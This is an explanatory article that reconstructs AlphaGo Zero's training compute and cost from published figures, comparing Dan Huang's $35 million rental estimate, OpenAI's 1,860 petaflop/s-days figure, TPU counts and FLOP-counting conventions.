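# Outside estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute and cost

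## What DeepMind disclosed about training AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, introduced it in a Nature paper in October 2017. It started with only the rules of the game, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had first studied human games. One of those versions, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), David Silver, the project's leader, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, reported that after three days of training the new program beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

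DeepMind published many details of AlphaGo Zero's training, but not the total compute or its cost. The best-known outside estimates are about $35 million in rented chip time, from the blogger Dan Huang, and about 1,860 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total arithmetic), from the AI company OpenAI. Both estimates use the same few published numbers, along with guesses about one number that DeepMind left out.

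### How the program learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search method called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses those outputs to look ahead by running simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position, favouring moves that look promising or that earlier simulations have rarely tried, until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to its running averages for the moves that led there. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move during training.

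*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 1,600 simulations as simulated games, which is a little misleading. Older Go programs did play random games to the end to see who won. AlphaGo Zero relies on the network's estimate instead, so one simulation normally takes one pass through the network. Most of the later compute calculations depend on this.

The program learned from the gap between the network and the search. A search of 1,600 simulations picks better moves than the network does alone, so its choices can serve as lessons for the network. AlphaGo Zero played games against itself (self-play), and for each position it stored the search's preferences among the moves and, once the game was over, the winner. The training software then adjusted the network to reduce an error that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, writes as

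l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result (+1 or −1) and v is the network's prediction of it. The search's move probabilities are π, and the network's are p. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. An improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes AlphaGo Zero's training as three processes running in parallel. The strongest player so far generated new games by playing itself, other machines updated the network using recent games, and a third process tested the updated versions. A new version took over self-play only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current best.

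### The published figures

DeepMind trained the program twice from scratch, once for about 3 days and once, with a larger network, for about 40. The Nature paper contains these figures for the two training runs:

| | 3-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Search time per move | about 0.4 seconds | no separate figure |
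| Network depth | 20 blocks (39 layers) | 40 blocks (79 layers) |
| Network width | 256 channels | 256 channels |
| Update batches | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Positions per batch | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Hardware for updates | 64 GPUs, 19 CPUs | 64 GPUs, 19 CPUs |
| Machines for self-play | undisclosed | undisclosed |

Each block is a pair of network layers with a shortcut around them, except the first, which has only one layer, so 20 blocks make 39 layers. The width is the number of features that each layer computes at every point of the board. GPUs are graphics chips that also suit neural networks, and CPUs are ordinary processors. Each of the 64 GPUs handled 32 positions in every batch.

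The game counts don't include the test matches. If a new candidate appeared after every 1,000 batches and played its full 400 games, the 3-day run involved about 280,000 test games in addition to the 4.9 million. That adds about 6%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### The missing number

A University of Alberta course page on AlphaGo Zero, *what we don't know*, lists the number and type of machines DeepMind used for training as the first unknown. The 64 GPUs only updated the network, so other hardware had to play the games, and play them very fast.

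Dan Huang (2018), in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, calculated that DeepMind would have needed 1,595 machines to play AlphaGo Zero's training games in three days. DeepMind reported 4.9 million complete games in 72 hours. Huang assumed an average of 211 moves a game, which gives just over a billion moves. At 0.4 seconds a move, one machine makes 72 × 3,600 ÷ 0.4 = 648,000 moves in 72 hours, so it would take 13 years to play all the games.

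Go programmers had noticed the same gap within two days of the announcement. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a developer of Go and chess programs, rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on a consumer graphics card. In *Zero performance*, a thread on a computer Go mailing list, Pascutto (2017) found that one self-play move would take the card about 9.3 seconds, and the 29 million games of the 40-day run about 1,700 years. An earlier guess of seven years had treated the 64 GPUs as the whole training system. "Someone please tell me I missed a factor of 100", Pascutto wrote. Another member of the list pointed to a Reddit comment according to which DeepMind had used thousands of tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

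Dan Huang estimated that the 3-day run used 6,380 TPUs, assuming four in each self-play machine. *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), an essay on the site Modern Descartes, started from nearly the same inputs but counted one TPU per game and arrived at about 2,000. According to a footnote in the essay, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, confirmed that number. This second-hand confirmation is the closest thing to a disclosure of the TPU count.

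DeepMind's next paper gives a way to check. Unlike the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of TPUs used in training. Its subject is AlphaZero, a more general successor that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and that used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 of a newer type to update the network. In matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs and evaluated 16,000 Go positions a second. In self-play it ran 800 simulations in 200 milliseconds, or 4,000 a second. That is a quarter of the match machine's speed, about what one TPU would manage, and the ratio is the same for chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds also come to 4,000 a second.

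Each self-play game therefore probably used one TPU, which would put the total for the 3-day run near 1,600 TPUs rather than 6,380. This is an inference from rounded figures for a related program, but it agrees fairly well with the number that Aja Huang reportedly confirmed.

### How four TPUs came to stand for the training

Silver and Hassabis's October 2017 announcement included a bar chart of the power consumption of successive AlphaGo versions, labelled with their hardware: 176 GPUs for the first version, 48 TPUs for AlphaGo Lee, and 4 TPUs for AlphaGo Zero. These are the machines each version used to play a match, not to train. Four TPUs are enough for a match, which needs one search at a time, but the 3-day training run needed a billion searches.

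Many readers took the label to cover the training too. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* says AlphaGo Zero's training "involved four TPUs" and quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, marvelling at DeepMind's ability to train the system "in 40 days, on four TPUs". *AlphaGo Zero*, a post on the mathematics blog Complex Projective 4-Space, says the program was "trained on just four tensor processing units". A blog digest under the Nature paper's own title, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), divided 4 by 48 and credited the program with superior performance on a twelfth of the computing power, in a thirtieth of the time. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, opens more carefully. It says AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs, which is true of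 the playing program, but it mentions the three days of self-play in the same sentence, so a reader could easily connect the two.

The misreading also affected a remark by Silver. Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reported that he concluded at the press briefing that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". There is good evidence for a version of this. AlphaGo Zero won every game against AlphaGo Lee while using a twelfth as many TPUs during play. DeepMind also compared network designs, and Plaat reports that switching to the new type of layer and merging two networks into one each added about 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. A player with a 600-point lead wins roughly 97 games in 100. In a question session on Reddit, Silver's colleague Julian Schrittwieser likewise called the algorithm "still more important" than the data,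 and cited the gains in training efficiency.

Training still took a lot of computing. For the original AlphaGo, by Plaat's account, the network that judges positions took 50 GPUs one week to train. That was only one stage of several, and GPUs and TPUs aren't directly comparable, but 1,600 or more TPUs provide far more computing power. AlphaGo Zero's algorithm largely turns computing time into skill, and DeepMind had a lot of computing time to use. Aja Huang seems to have accepted this point, since an attendee's notes from a conference in Taiwan that November, *2017人工智慧年會筆記*, record him crediting hardware and TPUs with an important role.

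### Units of computing and meanings of cost

Researchers compare training runs by counting arithmetic operations rather than chips, because one chip can be many times faster than another. A FLOP, or "floating-point operation", is one addition or multiplication. The name comes from the usual number format, but TPUs can work in a simpler one, and estimates often count those operations as FLOP too. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days is therefore about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Chips rarely run at their advertised peak, and the share of the peak that a training run achieves is called its utilisation.

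Cost is more ambiguous than compute, because the "cost" of a training run can mean any of three amounts. Rental cost is what an outside customer would pay a cloud provider for the chip time, including the provider's profit. Purchase cost is the full price of the machines, which are later used for other projects. Amortised cost is the share of the purchase price assigned to one run, based on how long it uses the machines. For the same run, these amounts can differ by a factor of ten or more.

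Hassabis gave the press a purchase cost for the hardware. Nature reported that AlphaGo Zero needed four TPUs, "which Hassabis estimated to be US$25 million of hardware". Taken literally, that is more than $6 million a chip. Pascutto noted that $25 million was far too much for four TPUs, or for 64 GPUs, and made sense only if the Reddit comment about thousands of TPUs was right. Dividing the sum by the estimated number of training TPUs supports this. Dan Huang's method gives about 5,700 TPUs for the 40-day run, or about $4,400 each. Assuming one TPU per game instead of four gives about 1,400 TPUs, at nearly $18,000 each. Either would be a believable price for a specialised chip and its share of a server. The most natural explanation, though an inference, is that Hassabis was pricing the TPUs used for training and the reporter attached the sum to the machine used for matches.

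Hassabis's $25 million is the price of machines that remained in use after the run, whereas Dan Huang's $35 million is the cost of renting hardware for one run, so the similarity between the figures doesn't confirm either. Silver said on Reddit that AlphaGo had retired and that its people and hardware had "moved onto other projects". If the machines cost $25 million and last four years, a 40-day run uses less than 3% of their life, for an amortised cost of about $680,000 before electricity and salaries.

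## Estimating the bill from cloud prices

In February 2018 Google began renting TPUs to the public, which gave outsiders a price to work with. A month later Dan Huang multiplied that price by the chip time AlphaGo Zero's training games would have needed, and got about $35 million for the 40-day run. The arithmetic is correct, but two of the inputs are probably each too high by a factor of four.

### Dan Huang's calculation

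The method in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* uses five numbers: games, moves per game, seconds per move, TPUs per machine, and the price of a TPU for an hour. For the 3-day run they give:

4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ≈ 114,878 machine-hours

114,878 machine-hours × 4 TPUs ≈ 459,511 TPU-hours

459,511 TPU-hours × $6.50 ≈ $2,986,822

The 40-day run produced 29 million games and used a network with twice as many layers, so Dan Huang doubled the time per move to 0.8 seconds:

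29 million games × 211 moves × 0.8 seconds ≈ 1.36 million machine-hours

1.36 million machine-hours × 4 TPUs ≈ 5.44 million TPU-hours

5.44 million TPU-hours × $6.50 ≈ $35,354,222

Neither calculation uses the length of the run, which affects only the number of machines needed. Fitting the short run into 72 hours takes 1,595 machines, and fitting the long run into 40 days takes about 1,416. Renting half as many machines for 80 days would cost the same.

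Dan Huang left out the 64 GPUs that updated the network, reasoning correctly that they cost little by comparison. InfoQ (2018) reported that Google was renting out P100 GPUs for $1.46 an hour, and at that price 64 of them cost about $90,000 for 40 days. If DeepMind tested every new version in full, the long run also included about 1.24 million test games, which would add 4%, or $1.5 million.

Dan Huang gave the $35 million as a rough cost for someone outside Google to repeat the experiment. Huang noted that Google's own cost would differ because the rental price probably includes a sizable profit.

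### Game length and thinking time

The average of 211 moves is a guess, because DeepMind didn't publish the length of its training games. According to the Nature paper, DeepMind saved computation by having the program resign games it was clearly losing, which shortens the average. DeepMind turned resignation off in a tenth of games to check that the program was giving up fewer than 5% of games it could have won. Those games continued until both sides passed or the game reached 722 moves, so some may have been very long.

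Others assumed games of similar length. Dan Huang's bill would be $33.5 million with Pascutto's figure of 200 moves and $41.9 million with the Modern Descartes essay's 250, so game length is a fairly small source of error.

The doubled thinking time is also a guess. The Nature paper gives 0.4 seconds for a training search without distinguishing between the two networks, and its learning curve for the larger network comes from test games played at 0.4 seconds a move. If the larger network finished its 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds on the same hardware, the bill would halve to $17.7 million.

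However, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the arithmetic per simulation. DeepMind could have kept the search at 0.4 seconds by giving each game twice as many chips, but that would still have doubled the chip time. The chips could have done the extra work without taking more time only if they had been idle for much of the short run, so doubling the chip time seems like the better assumption.

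### What $6.50 bought

The price is a bigger problem. Google's launch announcement, which the research group AI Impacts quotes, set a rate of $6.50 an hour per "Cloud TPU" and described each one as "built with four custom ASICs" (chips). AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* also describes a board with four chips and a combined peak of 180 teraflops (trillion operations a second). An hour on one chip therefore cost about $1.63.

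The TPUs in DeepMind's machines were a different product from the rented ones. DeepMind (2018) stated that AlphaGo Zero played its matches on "4 first-generation TPUs", and compared the speed of one such TPU with a Titan V, a single graphics card. A first-generation TPU was one chip, while a rented board has four, so Dan Huang's calculation charges each four-chip machine for four boards, or sixteen chips. If one rented board can replace one DeepMind machine, the long run costs $8.8 million and the short run about $750,000.

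DeepMind didn't say which generation of chip it used to produce the training games, but it was almost certainly the first. The match machine used first-generation chips, and so did the machines that produced AlphaZero's training games a few months later. Google's rental service started with the second generation, so nobody outside Google could have rented the chips DeepMind used, and any rental price for the run is for different hardware.

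Dan Huang's post mixes two generations of TPU, combining a power figure for the old chip with a price for the new board. It compares the power consumption of the 6,380 TPUs in the short run to that of 12,760 human brains, or two brains per TPU. A brain uses about 20 watts, so this works out to 40 watts per TPU, roughly what one first-generation chip drew.

The chips also differ in speed. Google reported a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second for the first-generation chip, using 8-bit numbers, while each second-generation chip reached 45 trillion in a more precise format. Someone renting in 2018 might have needed two new chips to replace each old one, which would cancel half the saving.

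In practice, renting at the scale of Dan Huang's estimate would have been impossible. Google was offering Cloud TPUs "in limited quantities", and developers had to apply for a quota. The long run would have needed about 5,700 boards for 40 days, or nearly 90 of Google's 64-board "pods". A customer that large would also have negotiated a discount, and prices soon fell. By December 2019, the lowest public rate for a second-generation TPU was $1.35 an hour.

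### How many chips played each game

The other doubtful factor of four is the number of TPUs per game. Dan Huang took it from the machine used for matches, but DeepMind's published search speeds suggest that each training game used only one TPU.

The size of AlphaZero's fleet offers another way to check how many TPUs each game used. Silver and colleagues trained the Go version for 34 hours on 21 million games, at 0.2 seconds a move. If each game used one TPU, 5,000 TPUs could generate about 3.06 billion moves in that time, or 146 per game, which is plausible when the losing side can resign. If each game used four, there would be time for only about 36 moves per game, and Go games are rarely decided that early.

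Aja Huang's account also fits one chip per game. He reportedly said in a talk in Taiwan on 10 November 2017 that AlphaGo Zero used 2,000 TPUs for training, according to a Go forum member's summary in the thread *AlphaGo second paper released* (2017). The summary relies on machine translation, and the confirmation in the Modern Descartes essay may come from the same talk, so the two sources are perhaps not independent. Two thousand chips running for 40 days provide 1.92 million chip-hours. One chip per game requires 1.36 million, which leaves room for test games and idle time, while four chips per game would require 5.44 million, nearly three times the available total.

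The two corrections are independent, so they multiply:

| Assumptions for the 40-day run | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Huang's original | 5.44 million | $6.50 | $35.4 million |
| $6.50 buys four chips | 5.44 million | $1.63 | $8.8 million |
| One chip per game | 1.36 million | $6.50 | $8.8 million |
| Both corrections | 1.36 million | $1.63 | $2.2 million |
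| Both, with two new chips replacing each old one | 2.72 million | $1.63 | $4.4 million |

GPU prices give a similar estimate. Google rented out the V100, which uses the same processor design as the Titan V, for about $2.50 an hour. If DeepMind's comparison between the Titan V and its TPU is roughly right, 1.36 million hours would cost $3.4 million, which falls between the last two rows of the table. This is only a rough check, because DeepMind warned that the two designs "are not directly comparable". Still, a rental bill of $2 million to $5 million looks much more likely than $35 million.

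### What the run cost Google

Cloud rental prices indicate what an outsider would have paid for the training, but Google already owned the machines. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that the training cost Google about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run.

That figure rests on two arguments, whose ranges meet at $10 million. The first starts from a press report in which Hassabis put the hardware at "as much as $35 million" (Nature had reported $25 million) and mentioned that other DeepMind projects also used it. Carey adjusted for the shared use, added electricity costs, and got $10–30 million. The second starts from a rental bill of $35 million. Carey guessed that cloud computing costs outsiders about ten times what it costs Google, which makes the final run about $3 million and the whole experiment $3–10 million.

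Neither argument is very strong. The first counts a large share of the machines' purchase price as AlphaGo Zero's cost. If the machines last four years, $10 million of the $35 million covers the whole fleet for about 14 months, but the final run took 40 days. The second depends on a tenfold ratio for which Carey gives no source, and on a rental bill that is probably too high. The same ratio gives about $0.9 million for the final run if we start from $8.8 million, or about $0.2 million if we start from $2.2 million.

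Carey's allowance for earlier experiments is easier to defend. The Nature paper mentions a preliminary run that DeepMind used to tune the search. DeepMind tuned it again for the 40-day run, using the network from the 3-day run. The 3-day run needed only about 8% as much chip time as the 40-day run. But DeepMind had also trained AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same algorithm but learned from human games first, and a footnote in the AlphaZero paper implies that its training lasted about as long as AlphaGo Zero's. Counting Master as development could easily double the total.

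OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute gave a lower figure for the hardware. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs of the time used hardware that cost "in the single digit millions of dollars to purchase", with a much lower amortised cost. This statement doesn't mention AlphaGo Zero by name but presumably covers it, since it was the largest run in OpenAI's data.

This is hard to reconcile with the $25 million or $35 million from Hassabis, who had inside knowledge. Hassabis may have been counting more machines, or the cost of whole servers, while OpenAI may have been thinking of the chips. The disagreement matters less for the cost of the run itself, because both hardware estimates put it well below Carey's $3 million. Spread over four years, $35 million of hardware costs about $960,000 for 40 days, and anything under $10 million costs less than $275,000. These figures leave out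 electricity and staff.

Hassabis's $35 million matches Dan Huang's figure only by coincidence, since it is the price of buying the hardware and Huang's is the cost of renting it. If DeepMind had used half as many machines for twice as long, the purchase price would have halved and the rent would have stayed the same. If both figures described the same 5,700 TPUs, each TPU would have cost about $6,200 to buy and $6,240 to rent for 40 days, so Google would have earned back the full price of its hardware in under six weeks, which is implausibly fast.

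An accounting cost also leaves out the delay to other projects that could have used the chips, and no published figure includes that delay. According to the same forum thread, Hassabis told a conference in November 2017 that AlphaGo Zero was still improving when DeepMind stopped training it to free the computers for other work.

### What rebuilding the program cost

Several groups later built programs on the same principles. These programs are useful for checking estimates of how much computing the games needed, but they are a poor basis for estimating what DeepMind spent.

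Pascutto started Leela Zero, a volunteer project, soon after estimating that one graphics card would need 1,700 years to repeat the 40-day run. Members of the mailing list suggested starting smaller. Halving both the depth and the width of the network would cut the computation by a factor of eight, and also cutting the search to 400 simulations would bring the total reduction to a factor of 32. Pascutto noted that games played by a small network could later be used to train a bigger one.

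Facebook's ELF OpenGo followed in 2018. It stayed much closer to DeepMind's method and scale, with 2,000 V100 GPUs and a 20-block network like the one in the 3-day run. KataGo, by David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, needed far less. These are approximate figures, with rental costs at $2.50 per V100-hour:

| Program | Hardware | Time | Strength reached | V100-hours | Rental cost |
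|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' GPUs | Over two years | Above ELF OpenGo | 330,000 | $830,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 9 days | Beat top professionals 20–0 | 432,000 | $1.1 million |
| KataGo (2020 run) | 29 GPUs | 14 days | Level with ELF OpenGo | 9,700 | $24,000 |

The Leela Zero row is the least certain because it relies on a contributor's recollection that the project produced about 20 million games and that a V100 could play one in about a minute. ELF OpenGo's full run, which continued after the program had reached superhuman strength, also produced about 20 million games, at roughly two GPU-minutes each. In AlphaGo Zero's short run, a game took 1.4 chip-minutes if each game used one TPU and 5.6 if each used four. Since a first-generation TPU was about as fast as a Titan V, the rebuilds' times of one to two minutes also suggest that AlphaGo Zero used one chip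 per game, though the comparison is rough because network sizes and search settings differed.

Better methods later lowered the cost of training a strong Go program, but they don't change how many chip-hours DeepMind used in 2017 or show that its run was cheap. KataGo reached ELF OpenGo's level with about a fortieth of the GPU time because Wu used only a short search for most moves and trained the network to predict extra things, such as which player would own each point of the board at the end. In *AI and Efficiency* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that DeepMind's own AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute to reach AlphaGo Zero's level.

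The rebuilds may also have had an easier target. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody could play it against the later programs, and ELF OpenGo's developers compared their program only to DeepMind's 20-block networks. The $35 million estimate is for the 40-block network and its 29 million games. DeepMind didn't repeat that run for AlphaZero either. Silver and colleagues wrote "we do not reproduce that effort here", noting that AlphaGo Zero had trained for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee.

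## Estimating the compute by counting operations

The amount of arithmetic in a training run doesn't depend on who owned the chips or what an hour on them cost, so counting it avoids most of the problems with the rental estimate. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which appeared two months after Dan Huang's post, charted the compute used to train 15 well-known AI systems. AlphaGo Zero used the most, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. OpenAI didn't show how it calculated AlphaGo Zero's total, but DeepMind described the network in enough detail for anyone to count the operations. That count gives about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the figure usually credited to OpenAI.

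### OpenAI's two methods

OpenAI preferred to count operations directly. One pass through a network of known size takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions. In ordinary training, each example goes forward through the network to produce a prediction, and a backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that collects data on AI systems, explains why: each layer has to calculate how the error depends on its parameters and also how it depends on its inputs, and each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass. Training on one example therefore costs about three forward passes. For AlexNet, OpenAI's count was:

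1.2 million images × 90 passes over the data × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

A multiply-add, the basic step of a neural network, multiplies an input by a parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Each one counts as two operations, so the calculation includes a factor of 2.

When a paper didn't give enough detail for a count, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33% for GPUs. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five to six days, which gives:

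2 GPUs × 1.58 trillion FLOP per second × 5.5 days × 33% ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

(OpenAI rounded the inputs, so multiplying them out gives slightly different totals.)

The two AlexNet results differ by 7%, but the gap between the methods can be larger. For a 2016 Google project that used 800 GPUs to search for good network designs, counting operations gave 22 petaflop/s-days and chip time gave 31. OpenAI aimed to be correct "within a factor 2-3" and confirmed most of its estimates with the researchers who had trained the systems.

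### Where the 1,860 figure comes from

OpenAI's appendix has worked calculations for 11 systems, but not for AlphaGo Zero. The largest total is 79 petaflop/s-days, for a translation system, and it includes a rough factor of 32 to allow for the extra data in the production version. AlphaGo Zero appears only as a dot on a chart whose vertical-axis labels are a factor of 100 apart, so readers can't get an exact value from it.

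A footnote to Carey's July 2018 note includes the number 1,860 without a source or calculation. It probably came from OpenAI's data, since Carey was writing about OpenAI's chart and thanked Danny Hernandez, who co-wrote the analysis, for discussions. It also fits the headline figure of "more than 300,000x", since dividing 1,860 by AlexNet's 0.0054 gives 344,000 and dividing by 0.0058 gives 321,000.

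### Counting one pass through the network

DeepMind's Nature paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, describes both networks layer by layer. The input is a 19 × 19 grid with 17 numbers at each point, which record both players' stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it is. In the larger network, one layer converts this into 256 channels. The next 78 layers, grouped into 39 blocks of two, are all the same size.

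Each of these layers calculates 256 new values at every point of the board. Each value is a weighted sum over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood in all 256 channels of the layer before. One layer therefore takes:

19 × 19 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 ≈ 213 million multiply-adds

and the whole stack takes:

78 × 213 million ≈ 16.6 billion multiply-adds ≈ 3.32 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The first layer and the small output layers that produce the move probabilities and the predicted winner add less than 0.1%. The smaller network in the 3-day run has 38 full-size layers instead of 78, so a pass through it takes about 1.62 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

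Pascutto's timing test provides a check on this count. A GTX 1080 Ti graphics card took 9.3 seconds to run 1,600 passes. At 3.32 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a pass, that is 5.7 trillion operations a second, about half the card's peak of roughly 11 trillion. Epoch AI measured utilisation of 30% to 75% for networks of this general type on single GPUs, so the count looks about right.

### The total for the 40-day run

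This reconstruction uses DeepMind's game and simulation counts and the guess of 211 moves a game from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*:

29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 9.79 × 10¹² passes

9.79 × 10¹² passes × 3.32 × 10¹⁰ FLOP ≈ 3.25 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 3,770 petaflop/s-days. The same method gives 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 310 petaflop/s-days, for the 3-day run.

There is no factor of 3 here, because self-play only uses the network and doesn't change it. The updates do need backward passes, but they add very little:

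3.1 million batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.32 × 10¹⁰ FLOP ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Learning took only about 0.2% of the total compute because AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own training examples. In supervised training, such as AlexNet's, the examples already exist, so nearly all the compute goes into learning from them. AlphaGo Zero needed 1,600 forward passes to produce one position and the equivalent of three to learn from it. It also used each position only about once on average, since its training updates drew 6.3 billion positions and self-play produced about 6.1 billion.

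Even the games that tested each new version of the network took far more computing than the updates that produced it. Pascutto calculated that a single GTX 1080 Ti could produce a new version in 4.5 hours but would need 8.5 days to play its 400 test games. If DeepMind played all the test games, they made up about 4% of the computing in the long training run, some 20 times the updates' share.

The usual formula for supervised training gives about 7 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, which is too low by a factor of 500.

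### The twofold gap

The reconstruction is 2.03 times Carey's 1,860. That is within OpenAI's stated margin of error, so the two figures don't really conflict. Still, a factor this close to two invites an explanation, and there are several candidates:

| Assumptions | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| 211 moves a game, two operations per multiply-add | 3,770 |
| 211 moves a game, one operation per multiply-add | 1,880 |
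| 146 moves a game, two operations per multiply-add | 2,610 |
| 146 moves a game, and a quarter of the passes saved | 1,960 |
| Carey's figure | 1,860 |

Counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two brings the total within about 1% of Carey's figure. This mistake is easy to make because both conventions are common. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) uses both. It gives the first TPU's peak speed as 92 trillion operations a second, which is 65,536 multiply-add units times 700 million cycles a second, times two operations per multiply-add. But the paper's table of workloads includes a network, evidently AlphaGo's, that performs 2,888 operations for each byte of parameters, which is 361 board points times a batch of eight positions, with each multiply-add counted once.

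However, OpenAI said that it counted additions and multiplications separately, and it did so in its AlexNet calculation. It would have had to make an exception for AlphaGo Zero, the largest system on the chart.

Shorter games would also lower the total. The 146-move figure comes from the number of TPUs AlphaZero used, assuming each ran one game at a time. Game length could explain the whole gap only if AlphaGo Zero's games averaged about 104 moves, which seems too short even with early resignation.

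The program could also have saved passes by reusing earlier work. After each move, AlphaGo Zero kept the part of the search that followed from the move it had played. This saved passes only if the 1,600 simulations per move included those it had kept, and DeepMind's description is unclear on whether they did. The 40-day run also used a transposition table, which lets a search recognise a position it has already reached by a different order of moves. A simulation that reaches the end of a game needs no pass, because the rules determine the winner.

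Another number from OpenAI's data makes the multiply-add explanation less convincing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reported that, in OpenAI's analysis, AlphaGo Zero's total was 4.4 times AlphaZero's. If AlphaGo Zero's total is 1,860, AlphaZero's is about 420. Counting AlphaZero's operations in Go, with 21 million games, 800 simulations a move and a network the size of the one in the 3-day run, gives about 665. The reconstructed total for AlphaGo Zero is 5.7 times that. Counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two would halve both totals and leave the ratio at 5.7. To get 4.4, OpenAI must have changed something else, perhaps by assuming that AlphaZero's games were about 30% longer.

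So the close match with 1,880 could easily be a coincidence. OpenAI would have to publish its calculation to settle the matter.

### Checking the count against the chips

The count also has to be possible on DeepMind's hardware. In the 3-day run, each game needed 4,000 passes a second, which at 1.62 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a pass comes to 65 trillion operations a second. Each TPU would have done about 16 trillion of these if four shared the work, as Dan Huang assumed, or all 65 trillion if there was only one.

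Whether a chip could manage this depends on the precision of the numbers. Jouppi and colleagues reported that the first TPU reached its peak only when both the network's parameters and the values passing through it were 8-bit numbers. It ran at half speed if one of the two was 16-bit, and at a quarter if both were:

| Number format | Peak per TPU | Share of peak, one TPU per game | Share of peak, four TPUs per game |
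|---|---|---|---|
| Both 8-bit | 92 trillion | 70% | 18% |
| One 8-bit, one 16-bit | 46 trillion | Impossible | 35% |
| Both 16-bit | 23 trillion | Impossible | 70% |

The count is therefore feasible with either number of chips, but one TPU per game requires 8-bit numbers and high utilisation. AlphaZero's match machine seems to have achieved both. It evaluated 4,000 Go positions a second per TPU, and a first-generation chip running a network of this size could reach that speed only in 8-bit arithmetic. This supports the earlier inference that each training game used one TPU.

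The chip's speed limit also helps estimate the thinking time in the 40-day run, which Dan Huang had doubled to 0.8 seconds without direct evidence. At 0.4 seconds, the larger network would have to run 4,000 times a second, which takes 133 trillion operations a second, well over the peak of a single TPU. If each game had one chip, the search must have taken longer than that. At 0.8 seconds, the chip would have run at about the same fraction of its peak speed as in the short run.

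OpenAI's chip-time method can now provide a second estimate of the total. It uses the 2,000 TPUs that Aja Huang reportedly mentioned:

2,000 TPUs × 92 trillion operations per second × 40 days × 33% ≈ 2,430 petaflop/s-days

This falls between 1,860 and 3,770. The lower figure implies a utilisation of 25%, and the higher one 51%. Neither is implausible, so the chip-time estimate doesn't show which figure is right. The operation count seems the better guide because it doesn't depend on a second-hand chip total or a guess about utilisation. Epoch AI also recommends counting operations, and found that the two methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7 for a handful of systems where it could apply both. Here they differ by a factor of 1.6.

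### Epoch AI's rules for estimates

Epoch AI maintains a database of more than 3,500 AI models, which many people use to look up training compute. Its rules support the choices in the reconstruction. According to its documentation, Epoch AI treats a multiply-add as two FLOP, prefers counting operations to estimating compute from chip time, and counts integer operations without adjusting for precision.

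The last rule matters for comparisons with AlexNet. OpenAI followed it too, and admitted that it made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. AlexNet's GPUs did floating-point arithmetic, while AlphaGo Zero's TPUs probably did most of their work on 8-bit integers. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying these takes one-sixth of the energy and chip area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication. The 300,000-fold increase is therefore in the number of operations, and the increase in chips and electricity was smaller.

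Epoch AI also grades each entry by its most uncertain value. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10, and "Speculative" within about 30. The reconstruction should count as "Confident" because the architecture and the number of games are published, and reasonable changes to game length and search reuse move the total by a factor of about two.

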